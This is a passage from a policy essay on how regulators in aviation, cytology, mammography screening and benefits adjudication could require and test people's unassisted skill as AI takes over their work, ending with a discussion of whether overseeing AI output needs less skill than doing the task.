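Under Objective ET-08, the applicant should assess the risk that users will lose skills and reduce it through training based on an analysis of their needs. The applicant should also give users ways to keep their skills, such as practice in a controlled environment, and these skills "should be evaluated" at the end of the training programme to make sure they remain adequate. According to the paper, stricter measures are expected at Level 2B than at Level 2A.

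One of the paper's example uses is software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. Under ET-07, the applicant would work out what inspectors need to know about the software. Under ET-08, the applicant would consider whether inspectors might forget how to find damage themselves, and might then test them on images with the software off. ET-08 sets no pass mark or interval, so the applicant would have to decide how many images to use, what score is adequate and whether to repeat the test.

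This flexibility is useful because EASA could not write a list of manoeuvres for every job in aviation. But it also lets the company seeking approval decide what counts as success, so how well this works would depend largely on how closely EASA examined the choice of test.

Basing the strictness of the measures on the AI level makes sense, since people practise less when a system does more. But the level won't always identify the skills most at risk, because a tool with little authority can still take away a lot of practice. The X-ray software might be only Level 1 because an inspector still makes every decision, yet she could stop searching the images carefully and look only where the software points.

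### Who has the duty, and whether it binds

An applicant may be a manufacturer that will never employ the people who use its system. It can design training before the system enters service, but skill loss may appear years later among the staff of an airline or air traffic control service. The concept paper partly addresses this by linking ET-07 and ET-08 to provisions for organisations. Waller's presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, summarises these provisions as adapting training to AI and continuously assessing the ethical aspects. To be effective, this would require employers to keep testing people after the manufacturer's work was over, as happens under the American airline check.

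None of this is binding yet. The concept paper describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, meant to prepare applicants for future rules. EASA may refer to it when approving a project, so the objectives could still apply to a company in practice. But an airline that ignored ET-08 would not break any rule, and its pilots could keep flying, whereas pilots who miss the training in section 121.423 lose their right to fly.

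EASA (2025) surveyed 231 aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Respondents rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses. In the case concerning de-skilling, 89.2% wanted regulation, though some might prefer a training rule that never put their own licences at risk to a mandatory test.

EASA began turning its guidance into formal rules when it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal covers AI at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

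It is unclear whether ET-08 will become a rule in its 2024 form. EASA's summary of the proposal does not mention de-skilling. It presents the new specifications as a response to the AI Act's design requirements, which do not mention de-skilling either. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal includes human factors and ethics, which could cover it. Waller's presentation, from the same month, still listed the competency gap as ET-07 and the risk of de-skilling as ET-08. It also showed that EASA was revising the ethics objectives, keeping some unchanged and moving others into its human-factors guidance. EASA could therefore keep the substance of ET-08 under another heading.

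In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The announcement (EASA, 2026) does not confirm whether the new issue keeps ET-08. The issue adds Level 3, which includes operations where the user is remote or absent. At Level 3A, the user steps in only after an alert, so she gets less practice than at any lower level but may still have to take over at short notice. If EASA keeps its principle that higher levels need stricter measures, it will have to decide what skill to require of users who almost never do the work themselves.

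## How do medical rules test or count the work of people who read images?

EASA's objectives would let a company decide how to test whether its inspectors can still find damage in an X-ray image. Medical regulators decided this themselves long ago for people who look for disease. American law requires everyone who reads cervical smears to take a test once a year, and restricts those who keep failing. It requires doctors who read mammograms to read a minimum number of examinations, but doesn't test them. The British breast-screening programme sets a minimum number of mammograms and also tests readers with regular sets of cases called PERFORMS. All three schemes are older than today's AI, which affects each of them differently.

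### Ten slides in two hours

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells that a laboratory examines for cancer and for changes that could lead to it. Cytotechnologists usually search the slide first, and pathologists, who are doctors, examine what they find. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* blamed missed cancers on excessive workloads, poor quality control and badly educated staff. Congress responded with a 1988 law that requires periodic testing of each person who reads smears, according to *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of the scheme.

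Each person must sort the test slides into four categories: unsatisfactory, negative, low-grade abnormality, and high-grade abnormality or cancer. A correct answer earns 10 points, and the pass mark is 90%. The scoring reflects the harm an error could do to a patient, so a person loses 5 points for calling a high-grade abnormality or cancer negative. Someone who makes that mistake and gets the other nine slides right scores 85% and fails.

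eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories* sets out what happens next.

| Test | Format | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Annual test | 10 slides in 2 hours | A retest within 45 days, with no restriction on her work |
| First retest | 10 slides in 2 hours | Remedial training, and someone else re-examines every smear she reads |
| Second retest | 20 slides in 4 hours | She must stop reading smears until she has completed 35 hours of education and passed another 20-slide test |

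A smear reader can fail the test twice and keep working, though under supervision after the second failure, whereas an airline pilot who can't pass a check must stop flying at once. The laboratory must also test its staff and act on the results. If it doesn't, CMS can bar it from examining smears and suspend its Medicare payments for them.

The government published these rules in 1992, but nationwide testing began only in 2005. By January 1994 no testing programme had met the requirements, and many people doubted that anyone could get suitable glass slides to every laboratory in the country. The logistics are still awkward. The *2022 Proctor Instructions* from ASCP, one provider of the test, require a supervisor on site and forbid laboratories to send the slides on to staff elsewhere, so those staff have to travel to take the test.

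### Who fails the smear test

The failure rate dropped quickly at first and has changed little since, as CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* (2022) shows.

| Share failing the annual test | 2005 | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Pathologists with a cytotechnologist | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Pathologists without a cytotechnologist | 33% | 8% | 12% |
| Everyone tested | 9% | 3% | 2% |

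Most of the improvement came early. The overall failure rate was already down to 4% in 2007, according to CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results*. People may have become better at reading smears or only better at taking the test. Some of the weakest may also have stopped reading smears, since 110 people failed the first retest in 2005 but only 60 took the next one, according to *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*. The results don't show what happened to the others or whether laboratories missed fewer cancers, which was the reason for having a test.

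Critics think the test achieves little. CAP Today's *Pap proficiency testing* reports that only six physicians and no cytotechnologists failed two or three retests in the College of American Pathologists' programme between 2006 and 2013. The low number of failures is weak evidence on its own, because a test can raise standards by making people prepare for it. CAP Today's *On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS* reports that the college also objected that 10 or 20 slides are too few to judge an individual.

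The difference between the two groups of pathologists is the most relevant result for AI. Pathologists who normally see only slides that a cytotechnologist has already searched are allowed to take the test the same way, with the potentially abnormal cells located for them. Pathologists who work without a cytotechnologist have to find the cells themselves, and in 2021 they were more than five times as likely to fail. Some of that gap may be because pathologists who work alone read fewer smears or differ in other ways. Even so, a pass on prescreened slides reflects the work of two people, so it doesn't show that the pathologist could have found the abnormal cells alone. A pass with AI marking the slides would have the same weakness.

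### Normal working conditions

The 1988 law requires testing to take place "to the extent practicable, under normal working conditions". Two consumer groups sued over this phrase in 1993. The rules let a cytotechnologist examine up to 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, or 12.5 an hour, but the test gave two hours for ten slides, or five an hour. A court agreed in 1995 that the test did not strictly follow the law, and the government proposed cutting the time to 45 minutes.

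Nearly all of the about 760 responses opposed the change. People pointed out that a test contains far more abnormal slides than an ordinary day's work, and that 100 slides a day was a maximum, not a target. An appeals court then gave the government the chance to justify its original rule. The government did so in 2000, and the two-hour limit stayed in place.

The phrase causes a different problem when a machine does part of the normal work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes one such machine, the ThinPrep Integrated Imager. It uses image analysis to pick out the areas of a slide of most interest. The cytotechnologist looks at those areas and, if she sees nothing abnormal, completes the diagnosis without viewing the rest. Otherwise, she examines the whole slide.

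Her normal working conditions therefore include the imager, but the section of the regulations on the annual test does not mention automated imaging. According to CMS, the only help a test-taker may have is prescreening by a cytotechnologist. Specialists have complained that the test leaves out computer-assisted screening, which suggests that people usually take it with an ordinary microscope. If so, a cytotechnologist who spends the year looking at the areas the imager selects still has to search ten whole slides by herself for the test. The test would then be an unintended yearly check of unassisted skill.

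The test may not always exclude the imager. In 2009 CMS proposed allowing digital images in the test, along with longer intervals between tests and more slides, to keep up with changes in laboratories. The proposal never took effect, and the section on the annual test has not changed since 1994. But anyone who wanted to allow the imager could cite the wording of the law, so a regulator who wants to protect unassisted skill would do better not to copy that wording.

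New York State also requires laboratories to assess screeners more often when they start using a semi-automated device. The assessments must take place at least every three months during a screener's first year with the device, compared with every six months for others, according to Wadsworth Center's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). The requirement appears next to rules on recording how many slides each person examines, so it seems to concern how much work a screener can safely do with the device. The more frequent assessments last only a year, and loss of skill would probably take longer to appear.

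### Counting mammograms in the United States

American rules count the mammograms a doctor reads and do not require a recurring test. Under eCFR's *Quality standards*, doctors must have "interpreted or multi-read" at least 960 examinations in 24 months, or about 40 a month, and completed 15 units of continuing education in 36 months. The FDA chose this approach partly because there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms, as it noted when it proposed the rules in the Federal Register (1996).

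A doctor who reads too few examinations must read under a qualified colleague's direct supervision before working independently again. She must read 240 examinations this way, or enough to bring her total to 960, whichever is fewer, so a doctor who had read 900 would need 60 more. According to the definitions in eCFR, the supervisor reviews, discusses and confirms each diagnosis when they read together. The rule doesn't require this supervision for a doctor who reads enough examinations but reads them badly.

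Several people asked the FDA for stricter mammography rules when it last revised them. The agency declined to raise the minimum, to require continuing education through test sets with feedback, or to make a second doctor read the mammograms of anyone who missed performance benchmarks (FDA, 2023). It accepted that a higher minimum might have benefits, but feared that some doctors would not reach it and that women would lose access to screening. That concern is serious in places with few radiologists, but it is a weaker objection to test sets, which would take a doctor a few hours.

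The revised rules require each clinic to calculate three measures of its results, including its cancer detection rate, and to give each doctor her own figures. Inspectors check that the clinic has done the calculations but generally don't record the values. The regulations set no benchmark that a doctor's reading must meet. Inspectors might therefore never learn that a doctor was missing many cancers, even if the clinic had discovered it.

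The rule on doctors' qualifications doesn't mention AI either. On a plain reading, a mammogram read with AI counts towards the 960, because the doctor has still interpreted it. The FDA clearance summary for one product, MammoScreen 4, reposted by Innolitics, supports this reading. It describes software that marks and scores suspicious areas to help the doctor, and it warns against basing decisions on the software's analysis alone. A doctor could therefore meet the minimum without reading any mammograms unaided. If software alone judged a scan normal, the scan would presumably not count, since no doctor would have interpreted it.

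The rule also requires eight hours of training before a doctor works independently with a new "mammographic modality", the FDA's term for a way of making the image, such as film, digital or 3D mammography. AI that analyses the finished image is not one of these, so buying it probably wouldn't trigger even this requirement.

### Does reading more make people better?

American radiologists who read mammograms must read an average of at least 480 a year. The statistician Diana Miglioretti points out in AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* that, at five cancers per 1,000 examinations, some of them would see only about two cancers a year. With so few, a doctor has little chance to learn from her mistakes.

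Several European programmes recommend at least 5,000 a year, more than ten times as many. The British programme sets the same figure, and *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* requires services to audit whether all their readers reach it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* describes work by Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues in Norway, who noted that the figure rested only on expert opinion. When they compared radiologists' results with their reading volumes, they found the best range was between 4,000 and 10,000 a year. The 5,000 minimum falls within that range, though results may also suffer when radiologists read too many.

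According to AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance*, Rawashdeh and colleagues concluded that years of experience don't make up for a low reading volume. They found that readers with fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year performed worse the more years they had been reading, while those with more than 5,000 improved with experience. An American doctor who meets only the required minimum reads well under 1,000 a year.

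These comparisons can't prove that reading more makes people better, because good readers may choose, or be given, more of this work. They also can't show how much practice a reader gets from a mammogram on which software has already marked the suspicious areas. If searching the image builds the skill, 5,000 reads with AI might build only as much skill as far fewer reads without it, but the difference could be small if most of the benefit comes from later finding out who had cancer.

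### PERFORMS

British screening readers must take the PERFORMS tests as well as meet their minimum. Each test has 60 difficult cases, chosen with the help of a panel of ten experienced radiologists. About a third are cancers, confirmed by biopsy. Readers view the images at their own screening centre, record their decisions on a website and get immediate feedback on every case. Later they can see how they compare with all other readers in the country.

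A reader counts as an outlier if her score is more than one and a half times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of scores) below the 25th percentile of her peers' scores. She then receives advice, further training or a review of her practice. Unlike the smear test, the scheme has no fixed sequence of failures after which she must stop reading.

*Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, updated in September 2024, requires an annual comparison of readers' external test results with their real-life data. Staff also discuss their cancer detection rate, recall rate (the share of women they call back for more tests) and other figures at their yearly appraisal.

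PERFORMS scores only weakly predict performance in practice. Researchers compared 452 readers' scores with their screening results in England from 2013 to 2016. The correlation was 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for recall rates and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. The test scores accounted for 2% to 7% of the differences between readers. In a similar comparison of 536 readers, the correlation was 0.23 for missed cancers.

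Outliers did worse in real life. The 56 readers who had been outliers at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the rest, and called back about as many women. At these rates, an outlier who is the first to read 1,500 women's mammograms a year would miss about one extra cancer a year, though a second reader might still catch it.

The correlations are weak partly because the real-life figures are affected by chance. A reader with 4,500 first readings over three years would find about 35 cancers, so luck alone would change her detection rate a good deal. People may also behave differently in a test, where about a third of the cases are cancers and calling back a healthy woman harms nobody. The evidence supports using PERFORMS to decide whose work deserves a closer look, but not to take someone off the rota for one bad score.

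PERFORMS has another weakness that would matter more if every reader began to use AI. The outlier rule compares readers with one another, so if all of them lost skill at about the same rate, the average would fall but the number of outliers would not rise. The organisers could detect such a decline by giving new readers some old cases and comparing the scores with those from years earlier. A fixed pass mark, like the 90% in the smear test, would also show it, provided the test stayed equally hard.

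The same cases can also test software. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports that Chen and colleagues gave PERFORMS test sets to a commercial AI product. A screening programme could therefore measure the reader alone, the software alone and the two together on comparable cases. The current British guidance, *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (updated in August 2025), requires participation in "PERFORMS or equivalent" but does not mention AI, so it neither requires these comparisons nor specifies whether a reader who uses AI at work may also use it in the test.

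### When AI does part of the reading

In the United States, AI assists a doctor who still reads every mammogram, so it can change the kind of practice she gets without changing the number she reads. In Europe, two people normally read each mammogram, and AI can replace one of them. This reduces the number of human readings, but the remaining ones can still be unassisted if the software's result stays hidden until the reader has recorded her own.

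In a retrospective NHS study, using AI as the second reader cut human readings by 32%, from 288,616 to 195,983, and raised the number of cancers found from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000 women, according to HospiMedica. Pickover (2026), in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases*, reports a similar reduction, about a third, from British trials. RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes a Danish simulation on more than 249,000 mammograms, which found that AI could replace either reader and cut readings by about 49%, though replacing the second reader slightly lowered sensitivity.

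Suppose a service has ten readers who each just reach the British minimum of 5,000 readings a year, or 50,000 in total. A cut of 32% leaves about 34,000, enough for six people to reach the minimum. A cut of 49% leaves enough for five. The service could let four or five people stop reading, let everyone fall below the minimum, or ask the programme to change it. Keeping fewer, busier readers protects their individual skill but leaves the service short of people if the software fails.

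Not every service would face this choice. A reader who now does 7,400 readings a year would still reach the minimum after a 32% cut, and many services are short of staff. Services with too few readings could also take on work from others, which the remote-reading guidance already allows to relieve shortages.

*Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) warned that AI could have an "irrevocable impact on NHS capacity" to do a job, and called for proof that the software remained effective before staff moved to other tasks. British officials later withdrew it in favour of an evidence review and position statement. According to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the programme, so the minimum of 5,000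 still applies mainly to people who read without AI.

AI can also change which mammograms people see. If it replaces the second reader, a human still sees every scan. Under another option in the Danish simulation, the software alone decided the scans it rated low-risk or high-risk, and two people read only those in between. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth researchers weigh safety of using AI as breast imaging triage tool* reports that this cut readings by 49.7%. Readers in such a service would rarely see a clearly normal breast or an obvious cancer.

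A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a similar idea, in which the software decides alone only when it is certain. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists' workload fell by 38% and that they made more mistakes on the scans the software was unsure about. Readers would keep these harder cases, but beginners need ordinary ones too. Rawashdeh and colleagues thought the best readers stood out by recognising what is normal, and this use of AI takes away normal scans.

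A French study avoided that problem by having the software remove only second readings. The software rated 76.6% of examinations low-risk, and those could have skipped a second human reading, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*. The total number of human readings would have fallen by about 38%, the same saving as in the Dutch study. But each scan would still have had at least one human reader, so readers would keep seeing ordinary cases.

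A minimum number of readings doesn't measure which scans a person reads or how much help they get from software. Suppose two people each read 5,000 mammograms a year. One reads a full range of scans without help, while the other reads only the scans that software found difficult, with the software's marks on the screen. Both would meet the current British minimum, although only the first would have had regular practice at the whole job.

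## Can a rule specify unassisted skill?

A rule meant to secure unassisted skill has to specify seven things, not just a minimum number of readings. Existing rules often leave one of them unspecified.

| Item | What the rule must settle | A gap in an existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the person must do | The World Medical Association wants doctors to be able to do "essential tasks" but does not list them |
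| Aids withdrawn | Which tools must be off and which may stay on | US airline rules require "manually controlled" flight without settling whether the flight director is off |
| Conditions | Which cases, how much time and how much warning | A pilot who knows that an engine will fail can prepare for it |
| Standard | What result is good enough | US airline pilots must "satisfactorily complete" their manual training |
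| Interval | How often the person must show the skill | Lawyers sit the bar examination once |
| Duty and examiner | Who must arrange the test and who marks it | EASA's draft objectives let the company seeking approval design the test |
| Consequence | What happens to someone who fails | US clinics calculate each doctor's cancer detection rate, but no benchmark obliges them to act on it |

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) argues that oversight laws such as the AI Act require a human to be present but don't specify the conditions of that human's competence. This is slightly unfair, since Article 26 requires deployers to find people with the "necessary competence". But the Act does not specify the other conditions.

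### An approach flown by hand

Flying an instrument approach is the easiest of the three cases to specify. A clause might read:

> Every 12 months, each airline pilot must fly a complete instrument landing system approach by hand in an approved simulator. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight director must be off from the start of the approach until she lands or completes a missed approach. The examiner must set the lowest cloud base that the procedure allows and add a crosswind without announcing it. On final approach, she must keep both guidance needles within three-quarters of full scale and her speed within 10 knots of the target. The airline must arrange the check, and a regulator-approved examiner who has not trained her that year must conduct it without coaching. If she fails, she may not fly passengers until she passes a new check.

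The tolerances are those in the FAA's *Instrument Rating* standards, which examiners use when pilots first qualify to fly on instruments. The needles show how far the aircraft is from the radio beams that lead to the runway.

The pilot still has a lot of help. She has the beams and the basic instruments, without which nobody could fly the approach in cloud. On many modern airliners, computers also translate her control inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces. The clause names the three devices that must be off, so it doesn't have to define "unassisted" in general. The standard is also easy to apply, because the simulator can record every deviation and repeat the same approach for the next pilot.

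### Mammograms read without AI

For the radiologist in the breast-screening service, the clause needs a prepared set of cases:

> Every year, each reader must read 60 screening cases she has not seen before, including about 20 biopsy-confirmed cancers. She must not see the software's marks or scores, and the software must not have chosen the order of the cases. She may use earlier mammograms and the normal viewing tools. She must read at the pace the service would need without the software. She has two pass marks, one for cancers found and one for healthy women correctly cleared. Each is the score 90% of readers reached on the same cases before the programme introduced AI. The service must give her time for the test, and the national programme must mark it. If she fails, a colleague must re-read all her cases until she passes a new set. If she fails again, she must stop reading until she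 has retrained and passed.

The size and make-up of the set follow the British PERFORMS tests, though 60 cases may be too few to decide whether someone can keep working.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a way to test whether people can detect errors without an automated checker, and much of it applies here. They recommend specifying the kind of error, using new cases whose correct answers independent experts have established, and planting known errors if natural ones are too rare. They also recommend counting false alarms, since a mammogram reader could find every cancer without any skill by recalling every woman for more tests.

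They also advise that the test should use the kind of cases people would face if the software failed. If a hospital switches its software off because it performs badly on images from a new scanner, the readers will be left with those images, so the test should include some. This conflicts with the pass marks in the clause, because nobody read images from the new scanner before AI arrived. The programme would have to ask a panel of experts to read the new cases unaided and estimate how hard they are.

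A yearly test also gives readers very little practice. Gan and Gan point to the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, which require both practice and testing. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. All operators also take an operating test each year. A screening programme could similarly require a minimum number of readings with the software hidden, in addition to the yearly test.

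### Benefit claims decided without a draft

When someone in Nevada appeals against a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the state's plan for a Google system to review the evidence from the hearing, check the law and produce a ruling for the referee to sign. Officials said this would take five minutes, plus 10 to 30 minutes for human review. Without AI, the process takes between 10 minutes and several hours. A clause for such a referee might read:

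> Every year, each referee must decide ten closed appeals from the full record. She may use the law, the policy manual and a keyword search. She may not use any tool that summarises the record, identifies the applicable rule, suggests an outcome or drafts text. She has as much time for each ruling as the agency allowed before it introduced AI. For each appeal, she must set out the decisive facts, apply the law and write her reasons. Two reviewers from another office, who do not know who wrote the rulings, must mark them. She passes if both would let at least eight of the ten stand. The agency must arrange the test. If she fails, then until she passes a new test, a colleague who has passed must independently decide each of her cases before she issues a ruling.

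This looks as complete as the other two clauses, but several of its items are much weaker.

The task covers only part of the job, because a referee also questions witnesses, and a closed record can't show how they would have answered different questions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) came as close as any study to testing this skill. Eight officials in Colorado wrote follow-up questions for 200 real past claims, with a language model's help in some weeks and without it in others. Six reviewers then compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them. But nobody answered the questions, so the trial couldn't show which ones would have led to the right decision.

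A pass mark is even harder to specify. Magesh and colleagues asked which of two sets of questions would be better to send, partly to avoid defining "good". Such comparisons can rank officials but don't provide a pass mark. A regulator could set one by comparing each official's work with a stored set of work from before AI, but the results from Colorado suggest that this standard would be too easy to meet. In 56% of comparisons, reviewers preferred what officials wrote without AI in the trial to what the agency had originally sent, and in 26% they preferred the original. The officials in the trial may have been better than average, but they also had no backlog and knew their work was being studied.

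For some benefits, there is no agreed right answer. *Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations*, a study plan on claimants with mental illness, notes that "work incapacity" lacks an independent reference standard. Researchers therefore measure how far experts agree. In *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, 40 psychiatrists assessed 55 claimants, with several rating the same videotaped interview. A test could accept any decision within such a panel's range, but the whole panel might be wrong. Reviewers could instead mark the reasoning. A possible model is the peer-review instrument that Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019) developed for German pension insurance in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*. An official could then pass by giving good reasons for a decision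 that other careful officials would reject.

U.S. law already requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to provide an examination for employees and managers who process compensation and pension claims, but compliance was poor between fiscal years 2016 and 2019. A summary by the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) estimated that 4,700 of the 10,800 people who should have taken the test in that period never did. About 1,900 of the 2,500 who failed did not get the training plan they needed. VA OIG's *VBA Did Not Consistently Comply with Skills Certification Mandates* (2021) gives as one reason that some managers did not know they had to provide it. Making an agency responsible for testing may therefore achieve little unless someone outside the agency checks that it complies.

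### What counts as unassisted?

Critics of such clauses can argue that no work is done without AI any more. Word processors suggest sentences, and some scanners use AI to produce their images. In Ohio, officials who decide unemployment claims used to search a 470-page policy manual, and the state has introduced generative AI to simplify that work, according to StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026). Taking away an AI-written draft would still leave the AI in the search tool. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that British officials decide asylum claims from summaries written by a language model, and that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked had failed. An official could write every word of her decision herself and still depend on AI for the facts.

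The best reply is to define the aids by what they do. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of how people learn with AI assistants, concludes that what matters is whether the AI replaces a person's thinking or leaves her engaged in it. Under this approach, a referee can use a spelling checker during the test, or a tool that finds every page containing "misconduct", but not one that explains which misconduct rule applies, because identifying the rule is part of what the test measures.

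This doesn't settle the case of the scanner, whose image the radiologist needs, but the purpose of the rule helps. If the rule exists so that people can take over in a failure, the test should allow them whatever they would still have in that failure. The scanner would still work if the detection software failed, so the scanner's processing can stay on. If the referee's search and drafting tools run on the same language model, an outage would remove both, so both should be off.

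A regulator would have to revise the list of aids often, and suppliers may add AI to a permitted tool without announcing it. Maintaining the baseline would therefore take continuing work, but I don't think that makes it unworkable where the examiner controls the equipment.

### Which tasks should the rule list?

Flying an approach or reading a mammogram is a whole task, but much professional work has no agreed list of tasks. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) takes task statements from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and scores how much each task involves producing something and how much it involves judging it. It also scores whether a current language model could do the task to a professional standard. A regulator could use these scores to find work that people are likely to stop doing. But the scores can't serve as a test of skill because, as Gan and Gan point out, they describe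 the content of the work and not anyone's expertise.

A rule doesn't need to cover the whole job. Aviation regulators test a few manoeuvres, chosen because pilots may need them urgently or because mistakes are deadly. An agency could test staff only on the decisions it could not postpone if its AI failed. An unemployment office might choose disputed dismissals, because claimants need the money quickly and the facts are often unclear.

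This works less well as the job becomes more varied. A policy adviser may write about housing one month and fisheries the next, and her most valuable skill may be noticing questions that nobody asked her. Any ten exercises would leave out most of her work, and they couldn't test whether she notices a question if the examiner has already written it down.

### How good is good enough?

There are three obvious places to set the pass mark, and each has a serious drawback.

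The level that people reached before AI is known to be achievable. But the organisation must have measured it before adopting AI, and it may not be worth preserving. Magesh and colleagues cite a 44% rate of incorrect food stamp denials in the United States, so a rule that kept officials at their old level could allow many mistakes to continue.

Requiring people to match the AI's accuracy confuses the standard for approving the system with the standard for the people who back it up, and nobody could pass if the AI were better than any human. Nevada's contract required the system to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. A referee who reached only 85% alone might still be good enough to keep appeals moving during an outage, and she might catch some of the system's mistakes.

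A minimum safe level fits the purpose best, but someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. The level also depends on what else the organisation can do in a failure. Gan and Gan note that the human skill needed may be small or even zero if the organisation can safely delay the work or get outside help in time. The organisation could also accept more false alarms in order to catch more errors. In their numerical model, one organisation's staff, with the same skill in both cases, detect 50.0% of errors without the checker if they wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and 78.9% if they wrongly flag 20%. A screening service could plan to recall more women during an outage and require less skill of its readers, but this would cause more needless biopsies and worry.

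A rule about taking over from the AI should require the minimum safe level of unassisted skill. If nobody has worked out that minimum, the skill level before AI is a reasonable substitute, provided the results were acceptable then. A rule about catching the AI's errors should apply its pass mark to cases the AI gets wrong.

### Training for the test, and tests that outlive the job

People may learn to pass the test without becoming better at the work, and one experiment hints that this can happen quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers worked with an AI agent that sometimes made hidden errors. They fixed 28% of these errors in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. They may have become better programmers in an hour, but more likely they had learned what to look for.

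People are less able to study only for the test if it includes new cases and unannounced difficulties. The problem matters less when the test closely resembles the work, because a reader who prepares by reading hundreds of mammograms without AI is doing what the rule was meant to achieve. It matters more for written examinations. Government Executive's *VA responds to low certification test grades with more training* (2006) reports that when many veterans' claims staff failed an early version of their open-book test, union officials called it poor and extremely detailed, and said staff had not known what to study or what level they needed. Telling them more would have been fairer, but would also have made it easier to study only for the test.

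The same test shows how a job can change while the rule stays the same. Its questions were written when each employee handled every stage of a claim. The department then divided the work among specialist teams and hired the research organisation HumRRO to find out whether the questions still fitted the job. Lauress Wise of HumRRO later testified that the department had decided to go ahead with the generalist test, which meant that specialists faced questions about work they no longer did.

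An expiry date is the simplest remedy. Each listed task could lapse after, say, five years unless the regulator finds that someone would still have to do it if the AI failed. This would stop a task from staying on the list merely because nobody had removed it, though the regulator could still be wrong about the future.

### Does overseeing need less skill than doing?

Oversight would not require this effort if people could judge work they couldn't do themselves, as a diner who can't cook can tell that soup is too salty.

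Translation offers some support. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators look for errors in machine translations from English into Portuguese, first without the English text and a week later with it. Of the 333 errors the translators reported, 98% appeared to be detectable from the Portuguese alone. For instance, a passage about the Great Wall of China used three different Portuguese words for "wall". The paper also describes an earlier study by Schwartz in which a subject expert, working only from the translated text, confidently corrected 87% of the sentences. Bilingual reviewers accepted 96% of those corrections.

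Schwartz's expert really did oversee a task without doing it, but needed a lot of knowledge of the subject. The other result is weaker, because professional translators know what a bad translation from English looks like. Also, if a translation drops the word "not" but still reads fluently, the Portuguese may show no sign of the error.

In the programming experiment, too, people caught errors more easily when there was a visible sign of them. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills an AI agent that wrote code for them. Participants readily identified a fault when the automatic checks failed and a comment explained it. When the checks passed despite an error, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The percentages are rough because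 there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they suggest that skill at the task helps an overseer more than familiarity with the tool.

The participants were also poor judges of their own oversight. In 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, similarly found that people who checked a language model's answers by searching online became more confident in the answers even when these were wrong. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone. Part of that success probably came from knowledge the people already had and the model lacked.

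Better AI may make fewer errors without making each one easier for an overseer to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models and found that larger size and further training made their answers much more accurate, but their explanations no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Overseeing a task is still a different skill from doing it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) treats checking a model's reasoning as a distinct task from solving the problem. Its participants, who were undergraduates or older, checked solutions to school mathematics problems that they could presumably have solved themselves, so the study can't show that checking needs less skill. How well people check also depends on what they are shown. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked facts did better, with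 no change in their own skill, when an assistant showed them only the evidence it had found. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's own judgement was right, and did not fall where it was wrong.

Overseeing a task can take less skill than doing it when a failed check or an obvious oddity exposes the error. When the output looks plausible and nothing else signals a problem, the overseer needs much of the skill of the person she has replaced, and the habit of using it even when the AI has already given an answer. An unassisted test is a sensible entry requirement for that kind of oversight, but it can't replace a test with the AI on, because even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five hidden errors.

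### Where specification works

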